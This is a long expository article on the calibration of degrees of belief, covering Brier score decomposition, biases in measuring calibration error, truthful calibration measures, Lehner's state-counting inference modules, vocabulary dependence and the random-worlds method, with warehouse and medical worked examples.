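# Calibration and provable reliability of degrees of belief in systems that answer unpredictable queries

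## What calibration is and why a user needs it

Calibration is the agreement between how strongly a person or machine believes things and how often those things turn out to be true. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain, about 20% of the days to which she gives a 20% chance, and so on. Experienced weather forecasters come close to this, according to *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of research on human judgment. Most other people do not, usually because they are overconfident. When experimenters asked people for ranges that had only a 2% chance of missing the true value, 20 to 50% of the true values fell outside them.

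Computer systems that report a degree of confidence with each answer can fail in the same way, and some of them receive questions that nobody knows in advance. *Inference Policies* (Lehner, 1989) describes an inference module that serves several decision systems, any of which may ask it about any proposition at any time. A designer who doesn't know the questions can't work on getting those particular answers right, so she has to look for a property that holds across everything the system might be asked. Lehner proposed calibration, which he called reliability.

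A *degree of belief* is a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that a system attaches to a statement. Suppose a system tracks a warehouse, and two of its basic propositions are "truck 4 has left" and "order 212 is packed". Each can be true or false, so there are four combinations. If the system also has the rule that truck 4 never leaves before order 212 is packed, it can rule out the combination in which the truck has left and the order is unpacked, which leaves three *possible states*.

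A set of degrees of belief is *coherent* if it obeys the laws of probability. This means that we can give the possible states weights that add up to 1, so that the degree of belief in each statement equals the total weight of the states in which it is true. For example, if the truck leaves only after the order is packed, a coherent system that believes to degree 0.9 that the truck has left must believe to degree at least 0.9 that the order is packed, and to degree exactly 0.1 that the truck is still there.

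Degrees of belief are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, and calibrated if they match how often the believed statements are true. A system can have either property without the other. If it believes a thousand unrelated statements to degree 0.9, it can be coherent even if half of them are false. If it believes each of the statements "p", "not p" and "p or not p" to degree 2/3, it is perfectly calibrated on them, because exactly two of the three are true whatever the facts are. But it is incoherent, because its degrees of belief in "p" and "not p" should add up to 1, and its degree of belief in "p or not p" should be 1.

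### Ten answers and what they score

Here are ten answers from the warehouse system, with the truth as someone later established it.

| Statement | Degree of belief | In fact | Squared difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck 4 has left | 0.9 | true | 0.01 |
| Order 212 is packed | 0.9 | true | 0.01 |
| The cold store is cold enough | 0.9 | true | 0.01 |
| The north gate is locked | 0.9 | false | 0.81 |
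| The night shift is fully staffed | 0.5 | true | 0.25 |
| Pallet 31 is on the upper rack | 0.5 | false | 0.25 |
| Forklift 2 needs charging | 0.2 | true | 0.64 |
| Order 215 is late | 0.2 | false | 0.04 |
| The loading bay is flooded | 0.2 | false | 0.04 |
| The scanner in aisle 6 is broken | 0.2 | false | 0.04 |

The unlocked gate alone does not show that the system is miscalibrated, because a system that believes statements to degree 0.9 should be wrong about one in ten of them. Only groups of answers can be evidence for or against calibration. To draw a *calibration curve*, one groups answers by degree of belief and plots the share of true statements in each group against that degree. The curve for the warehouse has three points: the share is 0.75 (3 out of 4) at 0.9, 0.5 at 0.5, and 0.25 at 0.2. A calibrated system's points would all lie on the diagonal. This system is overconfident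 at both ends.

The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, summarizes the curve as the average gap between degree of belief and share of truths, with each group weighted by its size. For the table, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The *Brier score* starts from single answers. It is the mean squared difference between degree of belief and truth, with truth counted as 1 and falsehood as 0, so lower is better. The last column of the table adds up to 2.10, and the score is 0.21. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split this score into parts, and Lichtenstein and her co-authors set out his result. Let b be the degree of belief in a group, r the share of truths in that group, w the group's share of all the answers, and m the share of truths overall, the *base rate*. Then

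Brier score = m(1 − m) + Σ w(b − r)² − Σ w(r − m)².

The term m(1 − m) depends only on the questions. The middle term measures miscalibration, as the ECE does, but with squared gaps. The last term, *resolution*, grows as the fraction of true statements in each group moves further from the base rate. It is subtracted because it is good for a system to give different degrees of belief to statements that turn out differently. In the table, half the statements are true, so the first term is 0.25. The other two are 0.01 and 0.05, and 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.05 again gives 0.21.

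If the warehouse system were replaced with one that answers 0.5 to everything, ECE would fall from 0.08 to 0, because half the statements are true and the calibration curve would be a single point on the diagonal. Resolution would also fall to 0, and the Brier score would rise to 0.25. The new system would be perfectly calibrated but useless to anyone who wants to know whether the gate is locked. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) make the same point in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* with a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a set of half dogs and half cats.

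Calibration alone is easy to achieve. For example, if every statement in a collection is accompanied by its negation, exactly half the statements are true in every possible state, so a system that always answers 0.5 is guaranteed to be calibrated. A proof that a system is calibrated is therefore of little use until the user knows how much resolution the system gave up to achieve it.

### Why measured calibration error misleads

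The warehouse system used only three degrees of belief, but a neural network may never output the same number twice, which leaves only one answer in each group. The usual remedy is to divide the scale into intervals, often fifteen of equal width, and treat all the answers in one interval, or *bin*, as a group. Binning can hide error. Suppose 100 statements are believed to degree 0.72, of which 82 are true, and another 100 to degree 0.78, of which 68 are true. Each group is off by 0.10. If one bin contains both groups, the average degree of belief and the share of true statements are both 0.75, so the measured error is zero.

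Kumar and his co-authors proved that, apart from sampling noise, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it, and that for any choice of bins there are cases in which the binned error is 0 while the true error is at least 0.49. They measure error as the root of the mean squared gap, but the argument also covers the ECE. Their experiment suggests that this underestimate matters in practice. They tested an image classifier, whose confidence they had already corrected, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its error appeared to be about 0.02 with fifteen bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large.

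Small samples, by contrast, can make a system look worse calibrated than it is. The group at 0.9 in the table has four members, so the share that are true can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Even a perfectly calibrated system would show a gap of at least 0.1 there, and it would get at least one of the four wrong in 34% of such samples. Because every gap counts as positive, whatever its direction, these chance gaps add up in the average instead of cancelling out.

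Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the effect by simulation. They fitted curves to the outputs of real image classifiers, drew repeated samples of artificial answers from a model that was calibrated by construction, and computed the binned error of each sample. With 200 answers per sample, the binned error was repeatedly large, although the true error was zero. In a further simulation, they found that an evaluator needs more than 10,000 answers to detect an error of 2%, and that with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% show up reliably.

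Better estimators exist, but none removes the difficulty. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) built test sets from real classifiers so that they knew the true error. Most estimators that fit their bins or curves to the same answers they use to measure the error gave too high a value, on 69 to 98% of the draws. The V-ECE estimator instead learns a correction to the degrees of belief from some of the answers and measures how much it helps on the rest. A poor correction can only lower the estimate, so on average the estimate stays at or below the true error. For yes-or-no questions, the median estimate was 84% of the true error. Berta and colleagues also proved that no unbiased estimator exists, even in the simplest setting.

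These difficulties are a practical reason to want a proof of calibration. A system that answers a few hundred unforeseen questions a year will take a long time to build a record large enough to distinguish a 3% error from none.

### Reliability and closeness to the truth

The Brier score covers both calibration and resolution, but the philosopher Jeffrey Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, draws on the theory of justified belief to argue for considering calibration separately. With all-or-nothing beliefs, a reliable method yields mostly truths, so it both gets close to the truth and deserves the confidence that goes with it. Dunn argues that with degrees of belief, a method can have one of these merits without the other.

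Dunn's example compares three methods of spotting birds. The first responds to a blue patch in a tree with a degree of belief of 0.95 that a blue jay is there, and a jay is there in 95% of such cases. The second responds to a red patch with 0.7 for a cardinal, and a cardinal is there 70% of the time, since berries are red too. The third also looks for blue patches but responds with only 0.6 for a jay, although a jay is still there 95% of the time. Their Brier scores, where lower means closer to the truth, are 0.0475, 0.21 and 0.17. The third method therefore beats the second, which Dunn finds absurd as a ranking of reliability, because 0.7 is the best possible answer given a red patch and 0.6 is plainly a bad one given a blue patch. The miscalibration term gives the ranking he wants, with 0 for the second method and 0.1225 for the third. Dunn argues that changing to another scoring rule would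 not help, because any rule that rewards closeness to the truth will favour methods that deal with easy questions.

How much this proves depends on whether the user can correct the system's stated probabilities. Someone who has watched the timid jay-spotter for a season can read its 0.6 as 0.95, and is then better informed about whether a bird is a jay than anyone can be about whether it is a cardinal from red patches alone. A first-time user has only the 0.6, which is too low. The case for Dunn's preference for calibration is strongest where nobody has had the chance to learn the correction, as is often true when a user asks an unforeseen question.

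Dunn considers an old objection, from the epistemologist Alvin Goldman, to treating calibration as reliability. If 70% of the things a person has an opinion about are true, she can be perfectly calibrated by believing each of them to degree 0.7, yet it seems silly to call her perfectly reliable. Dunn answers that reliability should also depend on the degrees of belief her method would produce in nearby circumstances. If the 70% is an accident, it would change with the circumstances, and she would no longer be calibrated. If it is stable, Dunn accepts that she is perfectly reliable, but uninformative, like someone who only ever asserts "p or not p".

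Dunn makes the same concession about two ways of diagnosing a broken finger. Of 100 patients with swollen fingers, 70 have a fracture. One method assigns every patient a 0.7 probability of fracture. The other also uses the patient's level of pain. It assigns 0.9 to the 50 patients in great pain, of whom 45 have a fracture, and 0.5 to the 50 with little pain, of whom 25 do. Both methods are perfectly calibrated, and any doctor would choose the second. Dunn agrees that it is better, but attributes the difference (a Brier score of 0.17 against 0.21) to a virtue other than reliability. His reply is consistent, but it means that, on his own account, calibration cannot be all that a user should ask for.

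In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), Teddy Seidenfeld argued that a calibration curve from a survey is useless unless one considers how the questions are related. If twenty of them depend on one fact, a mistake about that fact counts twenty times. Lichtenstein and colleagues had already noticed a related problem: a few questions with surprising answers (are potatoes native to Ireland or to Bolivia?) can make perfect calibration impossible for a whole group of subjects. A calibration curve thus describes a system's performance on a particular set of questions, and it may not carry over to others.

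Seidenfeld also held that long-run calibration cannot help us choose between coherent forecasters who learn the outcomes as they go, because each of them is practically certain of being calibrated, as Dawid had proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). In the short run, Seidenfeld argued, forecasters judged by a calibration score have an incentive to hedge, because they can improve their expected score by reporting a broad, predictable frequency instead of what they believe about the case at hand.

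Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) have since turned the complaint about hedging into a theorem in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*. In their example, many people have true probabilities of some condition scattered between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who knows each probability and reports it will hardly ever use the same number twice. Each group of people given the same number then has one member, so the share who have the condition is 0 or 1, and the ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who says 0.5 about everyone has an ECE close to zero. Hartline and colleagues showed that under every calibration measure known until then, a forecaster who replaces all the reports with their average never does worse, whatever the outcomes are. A forecaster can also be tempted to report more doubt than they have. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) gives an example in which an event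 that doesn't happen and one that does are repeated many times. A forecaster who answers 0 for the first and 3/4 for the second gets a perfect score on U-calibration, a measure based on the losses of people who act on the forecasts, although the average report is too low by 1/8.

Hartline and colleagues found a measure without this defect. A cut-off between 0 and 1 sorts the answers into two bins, those with degrees of belief below it and those above. Within each bin, the differences between degree of belief and outcome (1 if the answer is true, 0 if false) are added up and the sum is squared. The two squares are added and divided by the square of the number of answers, and the measure is the average of this result over all cut-offs. Its expected value is the same quantity computed with the true probabilities in place of the outcomes, plus a term for chance that no report can change. The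 first term is zero for a forecaster who reports the true probabilities.

The remedy covers outcomes that arrive independently and in one batch, and extending it takes care. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that the incentive to misreport returns if an evaluator applies a truthful yes-or-no measure to a classifier's confidence in the answer it rates most likely among many. A good score on a truthful measure also does not mean that forecasts are informative. With enough data, a forecaster who always states the base rate still has a calibration error close to zero on the new measure, as he must on any calibration measure that works.

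### What a user gains

Calibration matters in practice because a person who receives an answer has to decide whether to act on it. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, worked out what can go wrong in that decision. Their analysis is arithmetic on numbers assumed for illustration and is not based on an experiment.

A decision aid gives correct advice on 70% of problems. Its user, working alone, is right on 60%. She knows that the aid makes mistakes, so she considers each piece of advice and accepts half of them. After rejecting advice she has less time left for the problem, and her accuracy drops to 40%. If she cannot tell good advice from bad, the two together are right with probability

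0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55,

which is worse than either of them alone. Under these assumptions the result rises steadily with the share of advice she accepts. She has to accept two thirds of it just to get back to her own 60%, and she does best by accepting all of it, at which point she is no longer deciding anything.

Now suppose she has some judgment and accepts 70% of the good advice but only 30% of the bad. Accepting good advice gives her the right answer to 49% of the problems (0.7 × 0.7). She rejects 42% of all advice, half of it good and half bad, and solves 40% of those problems herself, which adds 16.8 percentage points. Her total is about 66%, which is better than she does alone but still worse than the aid's 70%. To overtake the aid, she would have to judge the same share of good and bad advice correctly, about 78% of each.

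Lehner and colleagues calculated other cases in which the pair does beat both of its members. If the aid is right only 55% of the time but the user accepts 90% of its good advice and 10% of its bad, the pair is right 68% of the time. In another case, the aid is right 70% of the time and the user can predict with 70% accuracy whether she would solve a problem herself. If she turns to the aid only when she expects to fail, and loses no time over the choice, the pair is right 74% of the time. Both results depend on somebody knowing where the mistakes are likely to be.

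Calibrated degrees of belief can help a user decide which of an aid's answers to accept. Suppose the aid is right 70% of the time, and the user is right 60% of the time on her own. The aid attaches 0.9 to half of its answers and 0.5 to the other half, and is calibrated. If she sees these numbers before she starts work, she can accept the answers marked 0.9 and solve the remaining problems herself, which gives 75% correct overall. Suppose instead that the numbers are noise, and the aid is right 70% of the time whichever one it attaches. The same rule then gives 65%, less than the 70% she would get by accepting every answer. An aid that attaches 0.7 to every answer is also calibrated, but its numbers don't help her choose which answers to accept. She needs calibration to compare the aid's chance of success with her own, and resolution so that the comparison favors the aid on some problems and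 her on others.

The gain also depends on the user being right where the aid is wrong. In the example with 75%, she solves 60% of the problems on which the aid is unsure, the same rate as on the others. If the aid's hard problems are also hard for her, the gain shrinks. Lehner and colleagues considered the extreme case, in which she never solves a problem that the aid gets wrong. With her accuracy still at 60% and the moderate judgment described above, the pair reaches 67%, compared with 74% if her mistakes were independent of the aid's. They concluded that the popular plan of building aids to imitate human experts may be misguided.

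### Three senses of "unpredictable"

A user has to treat the aid's 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right on the questions she actually asks. Whether she can depends on how those questions arise, and "nobody can predict them" can mean quite different things. A system might believe 1,000 statements to degree 0.8, exactly 800 of which are true.

The queries may be drawn at random, so that each of the 1,000 statements is equally likely to come up. Then the expected share of truths among the queried statements is 80%, however many the user asks about, though the actual share in a small sample may be far from 80%. Lehner had this in mind when he described the choice of queries as 'more or less "random"'. If queries are chosen this way, a system that is calibrated over everything it believes is also calibrated, on average, over the statements it is asked about.

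New queries may instead come *from the same source as past queries*. Perhaps the staff mostly ask about the cold store, where a faulty sensor misleads the system and only 60% of the statements believed to degree 0.8 are true. Although the next question is unpredictable, the 80% for the whole collection is the wrong figure for it. An operator can find the 60% by checking the answers to earlier questions, then correct the degrees of belief accordingly. Statisticians usually state the assumption behind this as *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the past and new queries is equally probable. It fails if the staff switch from asking about the cold store to asking about the trucks.

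*An opponent* may also choose the queries. A competitor who knows the facts and wants to discredit the system can ask only about the 200 false statements, so that the share of truths at 0.8 is zero. The average over all 1,000 statements does not protect against this, and neither does a record of past queries, because the opponent need not follow it. Someone who knows the truth and chooses the question after the degrees of belief are fixed can do the same to any system that gives true and false statements the same degree of belief. A guarantee against an opponent therefore has to limit what he knows or when he chooses.

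## A system that counts possible states

The inference module in Lehner's scenario cannot predict the decision systems' queries, so Lehner has it keep a description of the whole situation up to date. The module must be able to report a degree of belief in any of a fixed set of basic propositions, or in any combination of them formed with "and", "or" and "not".

He then asks for calibration over this whole collection, meaning that among all statements to which the module assigns a degree of belief X, the expected share of true ones should be X. He assumes that the queries are a roughly random draw from the collection, in which case the answers users receive are also calibrated on average.

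A module can do this without knowing any probabilities. It lists the possible states and believes each statement to a degree equal to the share of states where it is true. In the warehouse, truck 4 never leaves before order 212 is packed, so there are three possible states. The truck has left in one of them and the order is packed in two, so the module believes "truck 4 has left" to degree 1/3 and "order 212 is packed" to degree 2/3.

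### Why the shares come out exactly right

Two propositions with no rule connecting them, such as "the north gate is locked" and "forklift 2 needs charging", give four possible states. Statements that are true in exactly the same states count as one, even if their wording differs. Each statement is therefore defined by the set of states in which it is true, and there are 2⁴ = 16 such sets. Suppose the gate is actually unlocked and the forklift needs charging.

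| True in | Degree of belief | Statements | How many are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 states | 0 | any contradiction | 0 of 1 |
| 1 state | 1/4 | locked and needs charging; locked and doesn't; **unlocked and needs charging**; unlocked and doesn't | 1 of 4 |
| 2 states | 1/2 | locked; **unlocked**; **needs charging**; doesn't need charging; both propositions are true or both are false; **exactly one of them is true** | 3 of 6 |
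| 3 states | 3/4 | **locked or needs charging**; locked or doesn't; **unlocked or needs charging**; **unlocked or doesn't** | 3 of 4 |
| 4 states | 1 | **any tautology** | 1 of 1 |

The true statements are in bold. At every degree of belief, the share of statements that are true equals that degree. In another state, different statements would be true, but the last column would be the same.

The general proof is a matter of counting. Let there be N possible states, and write C(N, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of N. The module believes a statement to degree k/N if the statement is true in k states, and there are C(N, k) such statements. The true ones are those whose k states include the actual state. To make one of them, take the actual state and choose the other k − 1 from the remaining N − 1, which gives C(N − 1, k − 1) possibilities. The share of truths is

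C(N − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k) = k/N.

Lehner calls this *precise reliability*, meaning that exactly a share X of the statements believed to degree X are true, whatever the facts are. The definition no longer refers to an expected share, and only the choice of queries is random.

The proof requires the actual state to be among those the module considers possible. Suppose a driver breaks the warehouse rule and truck 4 leaves before the order is packed. Every statement about the truck and the order then has a counterpart that agrees with it in the three states on the module's list and disagrees with it in the fourth, which is the actual one. The module believes both statements to the same degree, but only one is true. This single false rule therefore leaves exactly half the statements true at every degree of belief, including certainty.

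If the rules are correct, the Brier score over all statements can be calculated with Murphy's decomposition, as uncertainty plus miscalibration minus resolution. Uncertainty is 0.25 because each statement comes with its negation, so half of all statements are true. Miscalibration is zero. Resolution is the variance of the degree of belief, which is 1/(4N) because a randomly chosen statement includes each of the N possible states with probability 1/2. The score is therefore 0.25 − 1/(4N), or 0.1875 for the four states in the table. Knowledge that excludes states improves the score, but with many states left it is hardly better than the 0.25 of a system that answers 1/2 to everything.

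### Whether any other system would do

Lehner also claims that a module can be provably reliable only if it uses possibility ratios, which it may combine with known probabilities in a particular way. For a module that knows no probabilities, this claim is true if systems must be coherent, but false otherwise.

A coherent system gives each possible state a weight, and its degree of belief in a statement is the sum of the weights of the states in which the statement is true. Suppose the system is precisely calibrated. No state can have weight zero, because the system would then have degree of belief 0 in the statement that this state is the actual one, which could be true. Let w be the smallest weight. Every statement believed to degree w is true in only one state, which has weight w, since the weights of two states would add up to at least 2w. If some other state had a larger weight and were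 the actual one, all these statements would be false, and the share of truths among them would be zero instead of w. So all the weights are equal, and the system's degree of belief in a statement is the number of states in which it is true divided by the total number of states.

Incoherent systems have more ways to be calibrated. For example, a system could give degree 1 to tautologies, 0 to contradictions and 1/2 to every other statement. The negation of each statement in the last group is also in that group, so the system is precisely calibrated, like the one that always answers 0.5. With three or more possible states, it is incoherent, because it gives degree 1/2 to each state being the actual one, and those degrees add up to more than 1.

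Even an incoherent system must match the possibility ratios on average if it is precisely calibrated. Suppose such a system believes M statements to degree X. In each of the N possible states, XM of them are true, which gives N × XM pairs of a state and a statement true in it. Each of the M statements is therefore true in XN states on average, which is a share X of all the states. A precisely calibrated system can depart from the possibility ratios only by grouping statements with different ratios and reporting their average, which lowers resolution. The system that counts states therefore has the highest resolution and the best Brier score of all precisely calibrated systems, coherent or not.

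Calibration thus singles out counting only when combined with a second requirement, which could be either coherence or audaciousness. Lehner's *Probabilities and reasoning about possibilities* (1991) lists all three as properties that an inference system should have. Coherence excludes the system that assigns 1/2 to everything uncertain. Audaciousness also excludes it, if audaciousness means keeping degrees of belief as far apart as calibration permits.

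*The Good Old Davis-Putnam Procedure Helps Counting Models* (2011) lists computing degrees of belief as one use for algorithms that count the states satisfying a set of rules. Such counting can be slow, because the problem is in general #P-complete, meaning that it is as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Small cases can still be counted exactly. *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (2026) uses exact relative counts to assess statements that might be added to a knowledge base. Its worked example has two individuals, three classes they may belong to and one relation between them, which makes ten basic propositions and 1,024 combinations, of which 425 satisfy the rules. For larger cases it recommends approximate counting, but errors in the counts then carry over into the degrees of belief, so calibration is no longer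 exact.

### Which statements people ask about

Ten basic propositions with no rules give 1,024 possible states and 2¹⁰²⁴ different statements, a number with 309 digits. A randomly chosen statement is true in about half the states, for the same reason that 1,024 coin tosses give about half heads. The standard deviation of the degree of belief in such a statement is 1/64, so about 99% of statements get a degree between 0.46 and 0.54.

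The effect grows with the number of states. In *Probable Probabilities*, the philosopher John Pollock (2007) points out that 99% of the subsets of a set of ten million objects have five million members, to within about 0.08%. He argues from such facts that, without other information, it is reasonable to assume a probability of 0.5 that a thing with one property has another, and to drop that assumption when evidence counts against it. The argument treats the things with both properties as a typical subset of the things with the first. Pollock restricts this kind of reasoning to "projectible" properties, roughly those from which one may generalize, and admits that nobody has a good analysis of projectibility.

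A module that really received random queries would therefore answer nearly all of them with a degree of belief close to 1/2. With 1,024 states, its resolution would be 1/4,096 and its Brier score would be 0.2498. Lehner's guarantee would hold, but users would learn almost nothing from the answers.

Users ask short questions. Only 20 statements affirm or deny a single basic proposition, 180 join two such statements with "and", and 960 join three. The module believes them to degrees 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which is a much wider spread. But these 1,160 statements are a tiny fraction of the collection over which the proof averages. Nor do users choose at random among the statements believed to each degree. This weaker assumption, which allows them to favor some degrees over others, would have been enough for Lehner's purpose. The 180 pairs are among the C(1024, 256) statements believed to degree 1/4,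 most of which are far too complicated for anyone to ask.

The system stays calibrated on short statements in one favorable case, when users are as likely to deny a proposition as to affirm it and no rules connect the propositions. A rule would upset the balance between affirming and denying. In this case, the pairs users ask about are a fair sample of the 180 possible pairs, of which exactly 45, or one in four, are true. Likewise, 120 of the 960 triples, or one in eight, are true.

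People rarely ask in such a balanced way. Suppose the ten propositions describe faults, such as a flooded loading bay or a broken scanner. The night manager wants to know whether two faults have occurred together, and there are 45 pairs to ask about. The module assigns each pair a probability of 1/4. On a night with no faults, all 45 answers are too high. She can get these errors without knowing the facts, simply by asking about faults, because faults are rare and the module treats a fault and its absence as equally likely.

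Repeating a question does not help either. If the staff ask every afternoon whether truck 4 has left, the module that has only the packing rule answers 1/3 every time, even if the truck has left on nine afternoons out of ten. The proof averages over statements with the facts held fixed, but a user with one recurring question needs an average over occasions for that one statement.

### The choice of basic propositions

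The answers to short questions also depend on the vocabulary the designer uses to describe the world, a standard objection that Lehner himself raises. Suppose the basic propositions are "Rover is a brown dog" and "Rover is a dog", with the rule that the first implies the second. Three states remain, and Rover is a dog in two of them and a brown dog in one. Adding the rule therefore raises the module's degree of belief that he is a dog from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers its degree of belief that he is a brown dog from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the rule only spells out what the words mean and gives no evidence about Rover.

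Another designer might choose "Rover is a dog" and "Rover is brown". She needs no rule, has four states, and gets 1/2 for a dog and 1/4 for a brown dog. Both modules are precisely calibrated over the statements their own vocabularies can express, so calibration gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Calibration also doesn't carry over from one vocabulary to the other. Suppose users ask the second module only questions from the first vocabulary. It gives 1/4 to "Rover is a brown dog", 1/4 to "Rover is a dog of another color" and 1/2 to "Rover is not a dog". If Rover is a cat, both statements given 1/4 are false, and no other statement gets 1/4 to make up for them.

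A cleverer way of assigning the numbers won't remove the problem. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller study what happens when procedures for drawing conclusions about probabilities must give the same answers under every legitimate translation between vocabularies. In one of their examples, nothing is known about an object. If "colorful" is a basic proposition, equal weights give it a probability of 1/2. If "colorful" instead means "red, blue or green" and these three are the basic propositions, it is true in seven of the eight possible states, so its probability is 7/8.

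They proved that when the starting knowledge consists of plain facts, a procedure immune to such changes can do little more than logical deduction. If the facts settle a statement, the procedure can give it a probability of 1 or 0. Otherwise the most it can conclude is that the probability lies between 0 and 1. Their sketch of the argument supposes that, with no starting knowledge, the procedure gives "colorful" a probability α strictly between 0 and 1. One legitimate translation turns "colorful" into "red", so "red" must also get α, as must "blue" and "green" by similar translations. But another translation turns "colorful" into "red, blue or green", so that must get α too. If an object has only one color, 3α must equal α, which is impossible because α is greater than 0.

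Halpern and Koller have some sympathy with the view that the choice of vocabulary should count as information, because it reflects what the designer thinks is worth distinguishing, but they see a difficulty. Two agents with different sensors would have different vocabularies. If neither had observed anything yet, it would be odd for them to hold different beliefs about the distance to a tree, and odder still for them to exchange those beliefs on swapping sensors. Halpern and Koller settle for procedures that give the same answers under some translations of the vocabulary but not all. A designer may want the same answers when "colorful" is replaced by "red, blue or green", but has no reason to want them when "red" is replaced by "sparrow".

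Lehner concedes that a theory of rational belief could hardly rest on possibility ratios alone. He recommends them as a policy for certain uses, arguing that people rarely list possible states arbitrarily. His example is Laplace's rule of induction, under which an event that has occurred on all n occasions observed so far has probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) of occurring on the next.

A learner can reproduce these numbers by counting. It starts with four propositions a, b, c and d, where a is the event of interest and the others are possible causes. These give sixteen possible states, and a is true in eight. When a occurs, the learner looks for an explanation and adopts the rule "if b, then a". This leaves twelve states, with a still true in eight, so the share of states in which a is true rises to 2/3. After the next occurrence, the learner adds "if c, then b", which leaves eight states, with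 a true in six, or 3/4. The rule "if d, then c" then leaves five states, with a true in four, or 4/5. These three fractions are Laplace's values for one, two and three observations. More generally, Lehner expects that the more often an event occurs, the more causes people will find for it, and the larger its share of the possible states will become.

This makes it plausible that ratios and frequencies rise together, but they need not agree, and Lehner offers no data on how closely they do. Of the five remaining states, b is true in three, c in two and d in one, so the rules have also lowered the learner's degree of belief in d from 1/2 to 1/5, although it has observed nothing about d. A more serious problem is that the rules are guesses, and the proof of precise reliability requires them to be true. If b ever happens without a, the actual state is no longer on the learner's list, and half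 the statements the learner is certain of are false. A learner that adopts rules freely brings its ratios closer to the frequencies, but it risks losing the guarantee of precise reliability, which was the original reason for using ratios.

### Counting worlds that contain statistics

A safer way to use frequencies is to include them in what the system knows. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996) did this with the *random-worlds method* in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*. In their example, a doctor knows that about 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis and that a patient named Eric has jaundice. A *world* specifies, for a population of some size, who has which properties and which person each name refers to. The degree of belief in a statement is the share of worlds fitting the doctor's knowledge in which the statement is true. Because the population is usually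 large but of unknown size, the method takes the limit of this share as the population grows, and then lets the tolerance in "about 80%" shrink to zero.

The result for Eric is 0.8, by symmetry. In any world that fits what the doctor knows, about 80% of the people with jaundice have hepatitis. The name "Eric" could belong to any one of them, and each choice gives another world that fits. So Eric has hepatitis in about 80% of the worlds. The argument works only if the doctor knows nothing else about Eric, but the answer is still 0.8 if she knows other facts about patients in general, such as how common hepatitis is among them.

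This matters for calibration because people ask short questions like "does Eric have hepatitis?" Suppose doctors ask it about every patient whom the system knows only to be jaundiced. The system answers 0.8 each time, and if its statistic is correct, about 80% of these patients have the disease. The average is now over patients rather than over all the statements one could form about a single situation. This result still assumes that the doctors do not choose patients by some sign unknown to the system. If they ask only about the patients who look sickest, the share with hepatitis may be well above 80%.

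The method also gives answers where the statistics conflict. Suppose that 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease, and that Fred belongs to both groups. Earlier methods relied on finding the one group whose statistics should apply to him. Here neither group contains the other, and the philosopher Henry Kyburg's system, for instance, gives only the range from 0 to 1 for the probability. Random worlds combines the two figures into one number. But the statistics don't guarantee that this number matches the frequency of heart disease among heavy smokers with high cholesterol, which nobody has measured, so the argument for calibration on patients like Eric does not extend to patients like Fred.

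When the known statistics don't settle a query, the answer again depends on the choice of vocabulary. If "white" is the only property in the language and nothing is known, the degree of belief that an object is white is 1/2. If "not white" is divided into "red" and "blue", it drops to 1/3. In another example from Bacchus and colleagues, about half of all birds fly, Tweety is a bird, and nothing is known about Opus. The degree of belief that Opus is a bird is 1/2 if the basic properties are "bird" and "flies", but 2/3 if they are "bird" and "flying bird". The degree of belief that Tweety flies is 1/2 either way, because the known frequency determines it. They suggest finding out which queries have such stable answers and accepting that others do not. This would help users, since the unstable answers depend on the designer's choice of words where evidence is missing.

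The known frequencies usually come from a sample, but random worlds fails to learn from samples. Suppose that 90% of the birds in a sample fly, and that Tweety is a bird. Random worlds gives a degree of belief of 1/2 that Tweety flies, where one would expect a value near 0.9. Two birds are enough to show why. There are four states, since each bird may or may not fly. Learning that the first bird flies rules out two of them, and the second bird flies in one of the two that remain. If ninety-nine of a hundred birds were seen to fly, two states would again remain, and the hundredth bird would fly in one of them. Bacchus and colleagues note that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had made a related observation decades earlier and apparently lost his enthusiasm for his own version of the method because of it.

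They also describe a variant that does learn, called *random propensities*. It assumes that birds have some unknown tendency to fly and initially treats all strengths of that tendency as equally probable. For two birds, this gives weight 1/3 to the state in which both fly, 1/3 to the state in which neither does, and 1/6 to each of the mixed states. After learning that the first bird flies, the system believes that the second does to degree (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, in agreement with Laplace. But the variant overgeneralizes, so that from the information that all giraffes are tall, it concludes that almost everything is tall.

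The weights are fair to the birds in the sense that exchanging the birds' names changes none of the weights. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) formulates the principle of indifference as the demand that probabilities stay the same when symbols are consistently renamed, and does not regard even this as a compulsory part of inductive logic. But the weights are unequal, so the system can't be precisely calibrated. The only statements it believes to degree 1/6 are "only the first bird flies" and "only the second bird flies", and if both birds fly, both are false. Equal weights would restore precise calibration, but then observing the first bird would again give the system no information about the second.

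## A system that knows some probabilities but not others

Many systems have some information about how probable the possible states are, but not a probability for each one. The warehouse's gate log might show that the north gate is locked on 80% of nights, and the staff records that the night shift is fully staffed on 60%. But nobody has compared the two to see how often both are true. Pollock (2009), in *Probabilities for AI*, treats this as the usual situation. Statistics supply some probabilities, but we generally want others that the data don't give directly.

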